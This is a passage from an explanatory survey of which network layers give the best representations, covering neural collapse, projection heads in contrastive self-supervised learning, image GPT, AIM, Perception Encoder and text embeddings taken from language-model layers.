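| ResNet-18 | Before the head | 1.762 | 20.1% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | After the head | 0.341 | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Before the head | 5.769 | 33.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | After the head | 2.748 | 32.0% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was better on the training categories but 11 to 25 percentage points worse on the other datasets. It was also better at recognising that an image came from an unfamiliar dataset, which fits the earlier finding that final layers are the most reliable for this. Across the layers of VGG17, more collapse correlated with worse transfer to four datasets (correlation −0.60).

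However, the two layers differ in more than collapse. The layer after the head is deeper, and its features have passed through fixed weights and had their length normalised. A better test compares the same position in networks that collapse to different degrees, and these results are less consistent. An ordinary VGG17 had an NC1 of 0.766 and an error of 49.5% on the other datasets, compared with 2.175 and 41.9% for the main network of the modified version. For ViT-Tiny, the modifications raised NC1 from 2.467 to 5.769 but reduced the error only from 52.7% to 52.6%.

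The choice of loss could affect transfer even when collapse hardly changed. Harun and colleagues trained one modified VGG17 with cross-entropy and another with squared error. NC1, measured before the head, was 2.175 for the first and 2.267 for the second, yet their errors on the other datasets were 41.9% and 59.6%. NC1 did not reflect whatever made the second network transfer so much worse. This weakens the case that collapse fully explains the differences between losses that Kornblith and colleagues observed.

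Batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics of the training data. Replacing it with a method that normalises each image separately raised NC1 from 1.401 to 2.175, meaning less collapse, and cut the error from 52.0% to 41.9%. The reduced collapse may have caused the improvement. But Harun and colleagues point out that statistics from the training data also fit other datasets badly, and that alone could have raised the original network's error.

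### Where class collapse can explain the gain

Class collapse works best as an explanation when the network was trained on class labels and the new task divides those classes or cuts across them. It is more plausible when the probe has few examples or a strong penalty on its weights. Rescaling the final layer's features and refitting the probe with a weaker penalty can help test the explanation. If the probe then matches the accuracy achieved with the earlier layer, the final layer preserved the distinction at a small scale. If it doesn't, the signal may have shrunk more than the noise or changed into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

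Class collapse is a less convincing explanation when the categories stay the same and only the images change. Recognising a blurred truck as a truck doesn't require differences within the class "truck", so shrinking those differences should help. But in Uselis and Oh's experiments, earlier ResNet layers did better on corrupted images. A likely reason is that corrupted images fall outside the tight clusters that training images form. The later layers would then do worse because collapse doesn't carry over to new data, not because they lose detail within a class.

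Networks trained without class labels need a different explanation. Some have training objectives that remove specific kinds of variation. Certain self-supervised image models are trained to be insensitive to changes in cropping or colour, and a language model could in principle collapse texts that have the same next token. But neither kind of model has a fixed set of image categories to collapse onto, so evidence from classifiers can't show that class collapse happens in them. Li and colleagues found that lower NC1 on downstream labels went with higher probe accuracy in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, but that relationship would hold for almost any useful representation, however its network was trained.

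## Projection heads in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised training builds its prediction task from the data, without human labels. For images, the task is often to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Most self-supervised methods train the main network, or trunk, with a projection head on top, like the one in Harun and colleagues' experiments, and discard the head afterwards. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this design as common to all five standard methods it covers. The trunk's final layer is therefore an intermediate layer during training, and it usually gives much better features than the discarded layers above it.

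### Contrastive training step by step

The best-known example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of N photographs and make two views of each by random cropping, flipping, colour distortion and blurring.
2. Run all 2N views through the trunk, a ResNet-50, which turns each view into a representation h with 2,048 entries.
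3. Run each h through the projection head, z = W2 · ReLU(W1 · h), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output z has 128 entries.
4. Compute the loss from the outputs z.
5. Adjust the weights of both the trunk and the head to lower the loss.

For two views i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch. Researchers call losses of this form InfoNCE. The loss is the cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick out the partner of view i, and with a batch of 4,096 photographs there are 8,190 wrong choices. Suppose instead that there are only two wrong choices, each with similarity 0.5, and that τ is 0.1. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, the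 classifier gives the partner a probability of 96%, and the loss is 0.04. If the partner's similarity falls to 0.6, its probability falls to 58% and the loss rises to 0.55.

### What happens to colour

Colour distortion changes the colours of each view at random, so colour does little to identify a view's partner. Suppose z had one entry for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1. For two views of the same photograph, the shape entries would always match, but with strong distortion the colour entries would match only half the time. The views' similarity would be 1 when the colour entries matched and 0 when they didn't. If the head dropped the colour entry, the similarity would always be 1. Training therefore pushes colour out of z, which makes z less useful for tasks that depend on colour, such as telling yellow tulips from red ones.

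The colour distortion is meant to stop the network from matching views by colour alone. Different crops of one photograph tend to have a similar distribution of colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could use this to match them without learning to recognise objects. When they raised the distortion from one eighth to full strength, the accuracy of a linear probe on the trunk rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, while that of a supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

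Chen and colleagues found that the trunk's output was more than 10 percentage points better on ImageNet than the head's. Training with no head at all also cost more than 10 points, and a linear head did about 3 points worse than the non-linear one. They conjectured that the head discards information about the transformations, which lets the trunk keep it. To test this, they trained small non-linear networks to predict which transformation a view had undergone:

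| What the probe predicts | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Added noise or none | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Edge filter or none | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

For the last three rows, pretraining also included the transformation being tested. z had as many entries as h, so a narrower output can't explain the drop, and the probes could also use information that isn't linearly readable. Accuracy on rotation fell almost to chance. The drop in the colour row is much smaller, but that row only tests whether a view is greyscale. A head could preserve that and still lose the difference between yellow and red.

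Keeping part of the projection head is sometimes better than discarding all of it. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), which presents SimCLRv2, the successor to SimCLR, used a deeper head and fine-tuned the network from different points in it. With few labelled examples, starting from the first layer of a three-layer head gave higher accuracy than starting from the trunk, especially for small models. Because the network was fine-tuned, this result doesn't directly show which layer gives the best representations when the network is frozen.

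### Probing every layer of the head

The title of *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) refers to cutting off the last layers of a trained network. The researchers put a head of three 2,048-unit layers on a ResNet-50 and fitted linear probes to the frozen outputs of the trunk and each head layer. With self-supervised training, ImageNet accuracy was up to about 30 points higher at the trunk than at the end of the head. The head's last layer was clearly better than the trunk, however, when the network was trained with ordinary supervision.

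The 30-point gap depends a good deal on the set-up. With a vision transformer as the trunk, the gap was at most about 20 points, and SimCLR did best at the first layer of the head. When Bordes and colleagues varied settings such as SimCLR's temperature, accuracy hardly changed at the trunk but changed a lot at the end of the head. With the Barlow Twins method, the gap was small at first and kept growing after about ten passes through the data.

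They also made pictures of 3D objects, controlling the object's rotation, the floor's colour, and a spotlight's colour and position. In a network trained with labels to predict rotation, linear regression recovered rotation best from the last layer. For other factors, such as one angle of the spotlight's position, the best layer was three to five layers earlier. In a network trained with SimCLR, all the factors were easiest to recover before the head, but at different depths. Rotation was easiest to recover at the end of the trunk's fourth and last stage, and the spotlight's colour at the end of the third. The trunk's representations get wider with depth, which should favour the later stage, so width is unlikely to explain why the spotlight's colour was easier to recover from the earlier one.

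The best layer also varied between ordinary datasets. For SimCLR, the trunk was best on ImageNet, but the first layer of the head was best on satellite images (EuroSAT), rendered scenes (CLEVR), and ImageNet when the probe had only 1% of the labels. The 1% result agrees with SimCLRv2. For a supervised ResNet-50, the head's last layer was best on ImageNet, and the head's second layer was best on CLEVR and photographs of places.

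Bordes and colleagues then trained a supervised ResNet-50 with a head on 250 random ImageNet categories and tested it on others. On new images of the training categories, all the layers did about equally well, with the head slightly ahead. On groups of 250 unseen categories, the layers differed much more and the end of the head was no longer the best. (The paper is inconsistent about which layer was. Its text names the trunk, and a figure caption names the first layer of the head.)

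When the categories stayed the same but the images were corrupted, cutting off the whole head did harm. The measure here is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, so lower is better:

| Probed layer of the supervised network | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Trunk | 63.3 |
| First layer of the head | 58.0 |
| Second layer of the head | 58.8 |
| Third layer of the head | 59.0 |

Removing two layers of the head lowered the error by one point, but removing the third, which left only the trunk, raised it by 5.3 and gave the worst result. Corruption doesn't change the task, and this network's head had trained on that same task. Uselis and Oh also found that using an earlier layer helped slightly on shifted versions of ImageNet. Bordes and colleagues conclude that people should test several layers instead of using the trunk by default.

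### Changing the positive pairs

All of these comparisons hold the network fixed and vary the downstream task. They suggest that the last layers do badly when the training objective doesn't match the task, but layers could differ for other reasons too. The contrastive loss might simply damage whichever layers are closest to it. Bordes and colleagues therefore kept SimCLR's loss and varied the objective by changing what counts as a positive pair, meaning two inputs that training pulls together. They compared three definitions:

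- **Augmentations.** The pair is two altered views of one photograph, as usual.
- **Neighbours.** The pair is two photographs that an already trained self-supervised model represents similarly, with the usual alterations.
- **Class labels.** The pair is two photographs from the same ImageNet category, and photographs from other categories serve as the wrong choices.

The trunk was much better than the head on ImageNet with ordinary augmentations. It was much worse with class labels, whether the probe trained on all, 10% or 1% of the ImageNet labels. Pairs of neighbours gave results in between, and considerably reduced the trunk's advantage on several datasets.

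This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the objective and the best layer moved. It rules out the ideas that a contrastive loss always spoils the last layers and that every layer in a discarded head must be worse than the trunk. Mismatch between the objective and the task evidently matters. The class labels removed a mismatch, but they also gave the network information about ImageNet's categories that augmentations can't supply. The neighbour pairs help check this because they involve no labels, although the model that chose them had learned from augmentations.

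Bordes and colleagues illustrated the change with a second model that generates pictures from a representation. When SimCLR was trained on augmentations, pictures generated from the trunk showed the same breed of dog as the original, but pictures generated from the last layers of the head often didn't. When it was trained on class labels, pictures generated from every layer showed the same breed. The labels made breed relevant to the objective because ImageNet has separate categories for many breeds.

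### Dimensional collapse

One theory of the projection head starts from dimensional collapse, in which outputs vary along only some of the directions available to them. Jing et al. (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained a SimCLR model on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of the head's 128 outputs. Its singular values measure how much the outputs vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions, and several were close to zero. The negative examples in the loss prevent complete collapse, in which every image would have the same output. Neural collapse is a separate phenomenon that concerns variation within labelled classes.

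Jing and colleagues derive dimensional collapse in two simplified networks. The first has one linear layer, z = Wx, and its augmentation is added noise. Under the InfoNCE loss, the weights follow

dW/dt = W X, where X = Σ_data − Σ_aug

Σ_data is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and Σ_aug is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of the same image. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). Suppose images differ along a colour direction with a variance of 1 and augmentation adds a variance of 2. X is then 1 − 2 = −1 in this direction, and after three units of time the weight has shrunk to e⁻³, about 5% of its starting value. The network loses information along any direction in which augmentation varies more than the data.

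The other network has two linear layers, and its outputs can collapse even when augmentation is weak. Once the layers align with each other, each singular value σ1 of the first layer grows together with a partner σ2 in the second:

dσ1/dt = σ1 · σ2² · x

where x is the strength of X in that direction. If the two values are equal, one pair that starts at a tenth of the size of another grows at a hundredth of its relative rate. Large values run away and small ones hardly move, so the product of the two layers is close to low-rank. The proof assumes that training has no momentum or weight decay, and that nothing normalises the outputs, although SimCLR does normalise them.

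On this account, dimensional collapse happens in the head instead of the trunk. Without a head, SimCLR's trunk collapsed and reached 51.5% on ImageNet, compared with 61.1% with a linear head and 66.5% with a non-linear one. Jing and colleagues then built DirectCLR, which has no separate head and applies the loss to only a fixed part of the trunk's representation. The other entries are still useful because a residual connection carries the previous block's output into them. DirectCLR reached 62.7%, slightly more than SimCLR with a linear head. But Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the trunk's last block in effect acts as a non-linear head, and that their theory doesn't fully explain why non-linear heads work.

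More recent work supports the view that collapse happens wherever the loss applies. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR with and without a head. Removing the head caused a sharp collapse in the last layer of the trunk but hardly changed the layer before it. They then trained without a head and added a penalty to the loss,

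α · ‖W Wᵀ − I‖²

where W holds the last layer's weights and I is the identity matrix. The penalty keeps the rows of W at length one and at right angles, so none of them can shrink to nothing. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 45.82% to 46.82%. Applying such a penalty to the whole network lowered it to 44.68%. One point is a small gain next to the 15 that a non-linear head brought in Jing and colleagues' experiments, though the two studies used different datasets. Collapsed weights in the last layer are probably only a small part of what makes headless training worse.

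The experiment on positive pairs is also hard to reconcile with dimensional collapse as the explanation. If a head maps every image in a category to the same point, its outputs for ImageNet's 1,000 categories occupy at most 999 of 2,048 dimensions. Bordes and colleagues didn't measure this, but training on class labels pushes the head toward such a collapse, and with that training ImageNet categories were best predicted from the head's output. The number of dimensions lost seems to matter less than whether the task needs them.

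### Features with unequal weights

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, offer a theory that includes the downstream task. In their model, an input is a list of independent features. Feature i is +φ_i or −φ_i, augmentation replaces its sign with a random one with probability α_i, and noise of variance σ² comes on top. One linear layer is the trunk and another is the head. They train with a contrastive loss that is simpler than InfoNCE, and assume either that training finds the solution with the smallest weights or that the two layers start out balanced. Both layers then have the same singular values. The weight of a feature that the network keeps is γ_i after the trunk and γ_i² after the head, where

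γ_i = √[ (1 − α_i) φ_i / (φ_i² + σ²) ]

Suppose shape and colour both have φ = 1, there is no noise, and augmentation never changes shape but randomises colour three quarters of the time. Shape has a weight of 1 after both the trunk and the head. Colour has a weight of 0.5 after the trunk and 0.25 after the head.

A probe needs more labelled examples to rely on a feature with a low weight, as with the birds' shape and background. Xue and colleagues measure this need by dividing the squared length of the representations by the squared margin between the two classes. For a task that depends on colour, the ratio is (1 + 0.25)/0.25 = 5 at the trunk and (1 + 0.0625)/0.0625 = 17 after the head. For a task that depends on shape, it is 1.25 at the trunk and 1.06 after the head, so the head's output is slightly better. Which layer is better depends on the task, as it did in Bordes and colleagues'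 experiments.

The formula also gives a low weight to features that are very weak or very strong in the pretraining data. To test these predictions, Xue and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto small photographs, trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and probed it on plain digits. The trunk's advantage grew as they removed the digit from one of the two views more often. When they varied how visible the digit was, accuracy at the trunk barely changed, while accuracy after the head rose and then fell.

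A linear head can't explain why rotation could be predicted from the trunk's output in SimCLR but only at chance level from the head's. Xue and colleagues therefore analyse a non-linear network that processes each feature separately. From suitable starting weights, a feature that augmentation destroys completely ends up with zero weight after the head but not before it. Training doesn't encourage the trunk to learn such a feature, but the trunk keeps some of the weight it started with. Weight decay would slowly remove this remainder, and in their experiments, a large enough weight decay eliminated and even reversed the trunk's advantage. The theory also assumes that a network trained without a head would produce much the same output as one trained with a head, which is plausible only if the trunk is large enough to perform the head's computation as well.

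### Heads in supervised training

This argument also applies to training with labels. Bordes and colleagues cite two studies, by Wang and colleagues (2022) and Sarıyıldız and colleagues (2023), that found projection heads highly beneficial in supervised training. Harun and colleagues' networks were also trained with labels, and their representations worked far better on other datasets before the head than after it.

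Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and probed them on its 100 narrow ones. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy on the narrow categories was 33.7% before the head and 29.7% after it. With a contrastive loss that used the broad labels to form pairs, it was 36.0% before the head and 25.7% after. On the broad categories, the two layers were within two points of each other. Training with a head and then discarding it can thus keep some class collapse out of the representation.

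If projection heads help because they weight features unequally, they should work without training. Xue and colleagues tested a fixed head that leaves the first entry of the representation unchanged and divides each later entry by a successively higher power of a constant. The table compares the accuracy of representations taken before this head, before a trained head, and from a model with no head. The UrbanCars test measures how well a probe adapts to a new mix of groups using 2 to 128 examples.

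| Test | No head | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits pasted on photographs | 77.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Narrow CIFAR-100 categories, contrastive with labels | 21.8% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Narrow CIFAR-100 categories, ordinary supervised | 31.4% | 33.7% | 32.2% |
| UrbanCars | 82.2% | 86.1% | 87.0% |

Xue and colleagues conclude from this that reweighting accounts for all or most of the benefit. That holds for the digits and UrbanCars. On CIFAR-100, the fixed head achieved a little under 60% of the trained head's improvement with the contrastive loss and about a third with ordinary supervised training, so trained heads seem to do more than reweight when the task is to divide the training classes.

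## Image models trained by predicting patches or matching captions

Users of a network with a projection head know which layers to discard. Many networks have no such head, but their last layers can still function as one. Some early evidence came from image models trained, like language models, to predict what comes next, in this case the next piece of a picture.

### Predicting the next pixel

Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, treated pictures as lines of text. They shrank photographs to as little as 32 × 32 pixels, reduced the colours to a palette of 512 and read off the pixels row by row. Their transformer, image GPT, is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each pixel's colour from the pixels before it.

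"Generative Pretraining from Pixels" used linear probes on three datasets of small photographs to test each layer of a 48-layer image GPT with about 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then fell until the end. On CIFAR-10, the final layer was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The best layer reached 96.3%, compared with 95.3% for SimCLR and 94% for a supervised ResNet-152, so image GPT would not have outperformed either model with its final layer.

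A supervised classifier's output head is a linear classifier, so if the network classifies well, a linear probe can read the training classes from its final layer. A network that predicts pixels well need not have such a final layer. Chen, Radford and colleagues suggest that image GPT works in two phases. In the first, the network gathers information from each position's surroundings to build a more global representation of the image. In the second, it uses this representation to predict the next pixel.

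Suppose the next pixel lies in the grey fur of a dog. The neighbouring pixels already make grey very likely, so knowing that the animal is a dog adds little. The output head computes a score for each of the 512 colours from the vector it receives. Two positions in the same photograph need different vectors if their next pixels differ in colour, but a patch of grey fur and a patch of grey road can share one. The training objective therefore favours turning "dog" back into "grey" in the last layers, even if this makes "dog" harder to read from their vectors.

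They don't have to erase it, though. The final vector has 1,536 entries and the head computes only 512 scores, so at least 1,024 directions have no effect on the scores except through the normalisation before the head. Information about the dog can survive in those directions, which may be why accuracy fell by only a few points. The two phases are an interpretation of the curve, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

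The late layers were still useful after further training. When Chen, Radford and colleagues trained the whole network on labels, attaching the classifier to the best layer made training faster, but attaching it to the final layer eventually gave higher accuracy.

*Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) introduced AIM, which predicts square patches instead of single pixels. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixel values, after normalising each patch. The models have between 600 million and 7 billion parameters, and the largest reached 84.0% on ImageNet with its trunk frozen. The probe used for this score learns which patches to attend to, because AIM's loss treats every patch separately and doesn't train the model to produce a single vector for the whole image.

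In both image GPT and AIM, lower pretraining loss was associated with higher accuracy on other tasks. Predicting pixels evidently teaches a network a good deal about images, even if the final layer doesn't give the best representations.

El-Nouby and colleagues tried to keep the trunk's final layer from specialising in the pretraining task by adding a head of 12 feedforward blocks, which they discarded after pretraining. The best representations still came from an earlier layer of the trunk. One possible reason is that the head processes each patch separately. Only the trunk can combine details from neighbouring patches, so its last layers may still have to gather what the head needs to predict the next patch.

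### Autoregression or unfamiliar data

Skean and colleagues also probed AIM, an autoregressive image model, on ImageNet. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, while the accuracy of the other four image transformers rose through to the last layers. Those four were ViT, a supervised classifier; BEiT and MAE, which fill in hidden patches; and DINOv2, which learns to represent altered views of a photograph similarly. Since AIM was the only autoregressive model of the five, they concluded that autoregression drives the middle-layer peak in images, as in text.

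One autoregressive model is weak evidence for this, because AIM also differs from the others in its training data and loss. MAE, which predicts pixels without being autoregressive, is a limited comparison because it is an autoencoder with a separate decoder that turns representations into pixels. Its rising curve shows that the layers before the decoder give good representations, but it is little evidence about layers that have to produce pixels themselves.

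*Layer by layer, module by module* objects that the pretraining data of ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE included ImageNet, so testing them on familiar photographs could hide a weakness that appears only on unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore took a supervised ViT with 86 million parameters, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and probed it on 11 datasets: flowers, pets, clip art, sketches, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and five kinds of heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. This was the ViT whose late layers did worse as the images differed more from its pretraining data, until further training on each dataset made performance rise with depth again.

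This shows that a network can peak before its final layer without being autoregressive, but it is less clear that distribution shift was the cause. The researchers had no direct measure of shift, so they ranked the datasets by the network's accuracy after further training and took lower accuracy to mean a larger shift. But heavy speckle also removes information from a photograph, which would make it hard to classify even for a network trained only on speckled photographs. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions is the most informative because the categories stay the same.

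The further training has a similar problem. It used each dataset's labels, so it trained the model on the downstream task as well as making the pictures familiar. Either change could explain why the final layers recovered. Continuing to train a self-supervised model on the new pictures without their labels would be a cleaner test.

The experiment also cannot rule out a role for the training objective, because it used a single supervised network and never varied the objective. According to the paper's abstract, distribution shift is the primary cause of the decline in deeper layers. The results better support the more cautious claim in the main text, that the advantage of intermediate layers is not merely a byproduct of the pretraining objective.

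AIM's middle layers gave its best representations on ImageNet, which is hard to explain by distribution shift. El-Nouby and colleagues drew a fifth of its training samples from ImageNet, so each ImageNet photograph came up hundreds of times during training. The pretraining objective and unfamiliar data can therefore probably each make the final layers worse.

To settle how much each contributes, researchers would need to probe networks with the same architecture and data but different objectives, using both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The Image GPT work partly does this. Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a second version to fill in hidden pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the autoregressive version at every layer. That doesn't show whether its best layer was in a different place. Bordes and colleagues' experiment with positive pairs is still more direct evidence that changing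 the objective changes which layer is best.

### Matching pictures to captions

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learns to match pictures to captions, rather than to predict pixels or a fixed set of categories. Its contrastive loss is like SimCLR's, except that the caption replaces the second view. The largest model has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, and it trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on 22 million captioned videos. After layer 50, a small attention module merges the patches into a single vector, which the loss compares with the caption's vector.

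The output works very well for tasks that resemble this training. Given only the names of the ImageNet categories, the model picks the right one for 85.4% of photographs. Bolya and colleagues tested the frozen model layer by layer on other tasks, and did the same with DINOv2 and AIMv2, a successor to AIM that learns to generate captions.

The table gives the scores of the best layer and the final layer on three tasks. Tracking means following an object through a video, segmentation means assigning a category to every part of a picture, and depth means estimating how far away things are. Higher scores are better for tracking and segmentation, but depth is scored by error, so lower is better.

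| Model | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, 50 layers | 56.8 at layer 32; 42.8 at the end | 41.5 at layer 44; 38.6 at the end | 0.249 at layer 39; 0.309 at the end |
| DINOv2, 40 layers | 58.5 at the end, its best layer | 48.7 at layer 37; 48.4 at the end | 0.279 at layer 27; 0.290 at the end |
| AIMv2, 24 layers | 54.7 at layer 13; 29.3 at the end | 41.6 at layer 20; 31.9 at the end | 0.311 at layer 16; 0.326 at the end |

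At its best layer, Perception Encoder had the lowest depth error of the three models, though comparing only final layers would suggest that matching captions teaches a network less about depth than DINOv2's training does. Results were similar for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object. Perception Encoder's final layer was much worse at this than its best layer, which was around layer 40 and about as good as DINOv2's best.

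DINOv2's performance stayed strong through the final layers on tracking and segmentation, which suit its training, but on questions about text in images it peaked in the middle layers and then dropped sharply. This is further evidence that a mid-layer peak doesn't require autoregression. The peak also doesn't seem to be simply an effect of unfamiliar images, because the best layer of the same frozen network depended so much on the task. But the datasets also differ between tasks, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the images.

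The final layer of Perception Encoder was best for captioning. Bolya and colleagues connected layer 41, 47 or 50 to a language model with frozen weights and trained the encoder further on 20 million examples. The captioning score measures agreement with captions written by people, and the other columns give accuracy in answering questions.

| Connected layer | Captioning | Text, charts and documents | Photographs | Videos | Average |
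|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 112.8 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 115.7 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| 50 (final) | 116.7 | 56.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 75.9 |

Layer 47 had the highest average only because the final layer scored 9 points lower at reading text, charts and documents. On the other tasks, the final layer's average was slightly higher. These encoders weren't frozen, so the further training evidently didn't fix the final layer's weakness at reading.

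### What the last layers are doing

Bolya and colleagues investigated why tracking peaked at layer 32. Up to that layer, each patch attends mostly to nearby patches. From layer 33, every patch also attends to a few patches in the background, which seem to collect information about the whole picture. Bolya and colleagues call these background patches global tokens and describe the last 18 layers as a decoder for global information.

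Their tracking method has no trained parts. It follows an object by finding the patches in the next frame whose vectors are most similar, so it needs vectors that stay tied to their location. Detection and depth estimation use trained models on top of the encoder, which can also benefit from global information. This would explain why both tasks work best several layers later. The change in attention and the drop in tracking coincide closely, but Bolya and colleagues didn't remove the global tokens to see whether tracking recovered.

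Image GPT's last layers seem to turn global content into local detail, which fits its objective because it has to output a pixel. The last layers of Perception Encoder seem to do the reverse, which fits a network that has to output a single vector for the whole picture.

A second experiment supports this. Bolya and colleagues improved the standard training recipe in eight steps and tested detection after each one in a smaller network with 24 layers. The best layer gained almost 10 points overall, while the final layer stopped improving after the first step. Larger batches and a higher learning rate helped the network match captions but didn't help detection at the best layer. After all eight steps, the best layer was six layers before the end. Bolya and colleagues infer that the network needs about that many layers to assemble its caption-matching vector, and that better training improves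 the general features in earlier layers without making those features appear in the output.

### Moving the features to the output

People who use an encoder usually want to take its output without searching for the best layer. Bolya and colleagues therefore trained Perception Encoder further so that its final layer would have the features they had found in its intermediate layers. They call this alignment tuning, and made one version for use with language models and another for spatial tasks.

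The language version of the encoder omits the last three layers. For training, layer 47 was connected to a language model with 3 billion parameters. Only the connection was trained at first, on a million examples. Then the encoder, connection and language model were trained together on 70 million pictures, documents and videos, using the language model's usual task of predicting the next token. Only the encoder was kept after training.

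The new final layer was the best in every category Bolya and colleagues tested. With a different language model attached, the score on text, charts and documents rose from 60.8 to 72.4, and the score for locating objects from a description rose from 66.6 to 71.3, although the 70 million examples included none of that second task. They attribute the second gain entirely to features the encoder already had. That may be too strong, because the comparison already used the original encoder's best intermediate layer. The further training probably improved the features as well as moving them to the final layer.

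The spatial version has two teachers. The first is layer 41 of the original network, kept frozen. Bolya and colleagues trained the final layer to reproduce layer 41's vectors while hiding 75% of the patches from the network being trained. Used alone, this teacher worked well for detection, depth and segmentation but not for tracking.

The second teacher is SAM 2.1, a model that outlines the object at any point a user selects. Bolya and colleagues selected 1,024 points in a grid to get 1,024 outlines per picture. Each location has a list of 1,024 scores for how strongly it belongs to each outline, and two locations on the same object have similar lists. They trained the encoder so that its vectors for any two locations would be as similar as the two locations' lists. Without the first teacher, this improved tracking but made the final layer worse at everything else, because outlines carry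 little information about what an object is.

Training with both teachers raised the final layer's tracking score from 42.8 to 61.5 and its segmentation score from 38.6 to 48.9. Both scores are well above those of any layer in the original network, so some of the gain must have come from SAM 2.1 or the training itself. The final layer's depth error fell from 0.309 to 0.275, but layer 39 of the original network still did better, at 0.249.

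The benefit was much smaller when Bolya and colleagues trained all the weights on detection instead of freezing them. The original encoder then scored 57.0 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and the spatial version 57.8.

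## Text embeddings from the middle layers of language models

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. People use embeddings to search documents by meaning, sort texts by topic and find duplicates. As with Perception Encoder, they can either take embeddings from an intermediate layer of the existing language model or train the model further until its final layer produces good ones.

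### Turning many token vectors into one

Most large language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. They use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so that the model has no access to the token it is learning to predict. The vector for "bank" is the same at every layer in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was robbed", because the word that settles its meaning comes later. Encoders such as BERT don't have this limitation, because their tokens attend to the text on both sides.

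The two usual ways of pooling a decoder's token vectors are to average them (mean pooling) and to keep only the last one (last-token pooling). Mean pooling includes the vectors of early tokens, which depend only on the beginning of the text. The last token's vector can draw on the whole text, but the late layers also turn it into a prediction of the next token.

The choice of pooling can change which layer looks better. Suppose every review has five tokens, as in "Awful food at this place" or "Lovely food at this place", and each token's vector has a single entry. At an earlier layer, the first token holds −1 for "awful" or +1 for "lovely", and the other four hold 0. At a later layer, attention has copied the verdict to the last token. The first four tokens now hold guesses about the words that follow them, which vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. The mean still contains a signal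 of ±0.2, but with noise of standard deviation 0.4. A linear probe would then have these accuracies:

| Layer | Mean pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100% | 50% |
| Later | 69% | 100% |

A layer curve would fall with mean pooling and rise with last-token pooling, although both describe the same network.

Real models show a similar difference. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) plotted 617 layer curves for 25 language models with 66 to 581 million parameters. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of cases with mean pooling. It was in the last third in 67% of cases with the vector of the CLS token, a special token that BERT-style encoders place at the start of a text. They used mean pooling only for classification, so the tasks could explain part of this difference, but it also appears within classification, where only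 23% of single-token curves peaked in the first third. Their four decoder-only models answered only multiple-choice questions, so these results provide little evidence about embeddings from decoders.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared mean pooling with last-token pooling in decoders, using sets of three sentences. One set has "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that only changes "open" to "closed". A layer succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, mean pooling generally did better than the last token, though the gap was small for picture descriptions like the one above. Success with mean pooling often dipped around the middle of the network and then recovered, while success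 with the last token stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers.

### How MTEB scores an embedding

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a collection of datasets for comparing embeddings. Its tasks use them in different ways:

- **Classification.** A linear probe predicts each text's label from its embedding.
- **Clustering.** An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings without labels. The score, V-measure, is high when each group contains one category and each category falls into one group.
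- **Reranking.** Each query comes with a list of candidate texts, sorted by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The score is high when the relevant candidates come first.
- **Sentence similarity.** The score is the rank correlation between the similarity of two embeddings and people's ratings of how close the sentences are in meaning.

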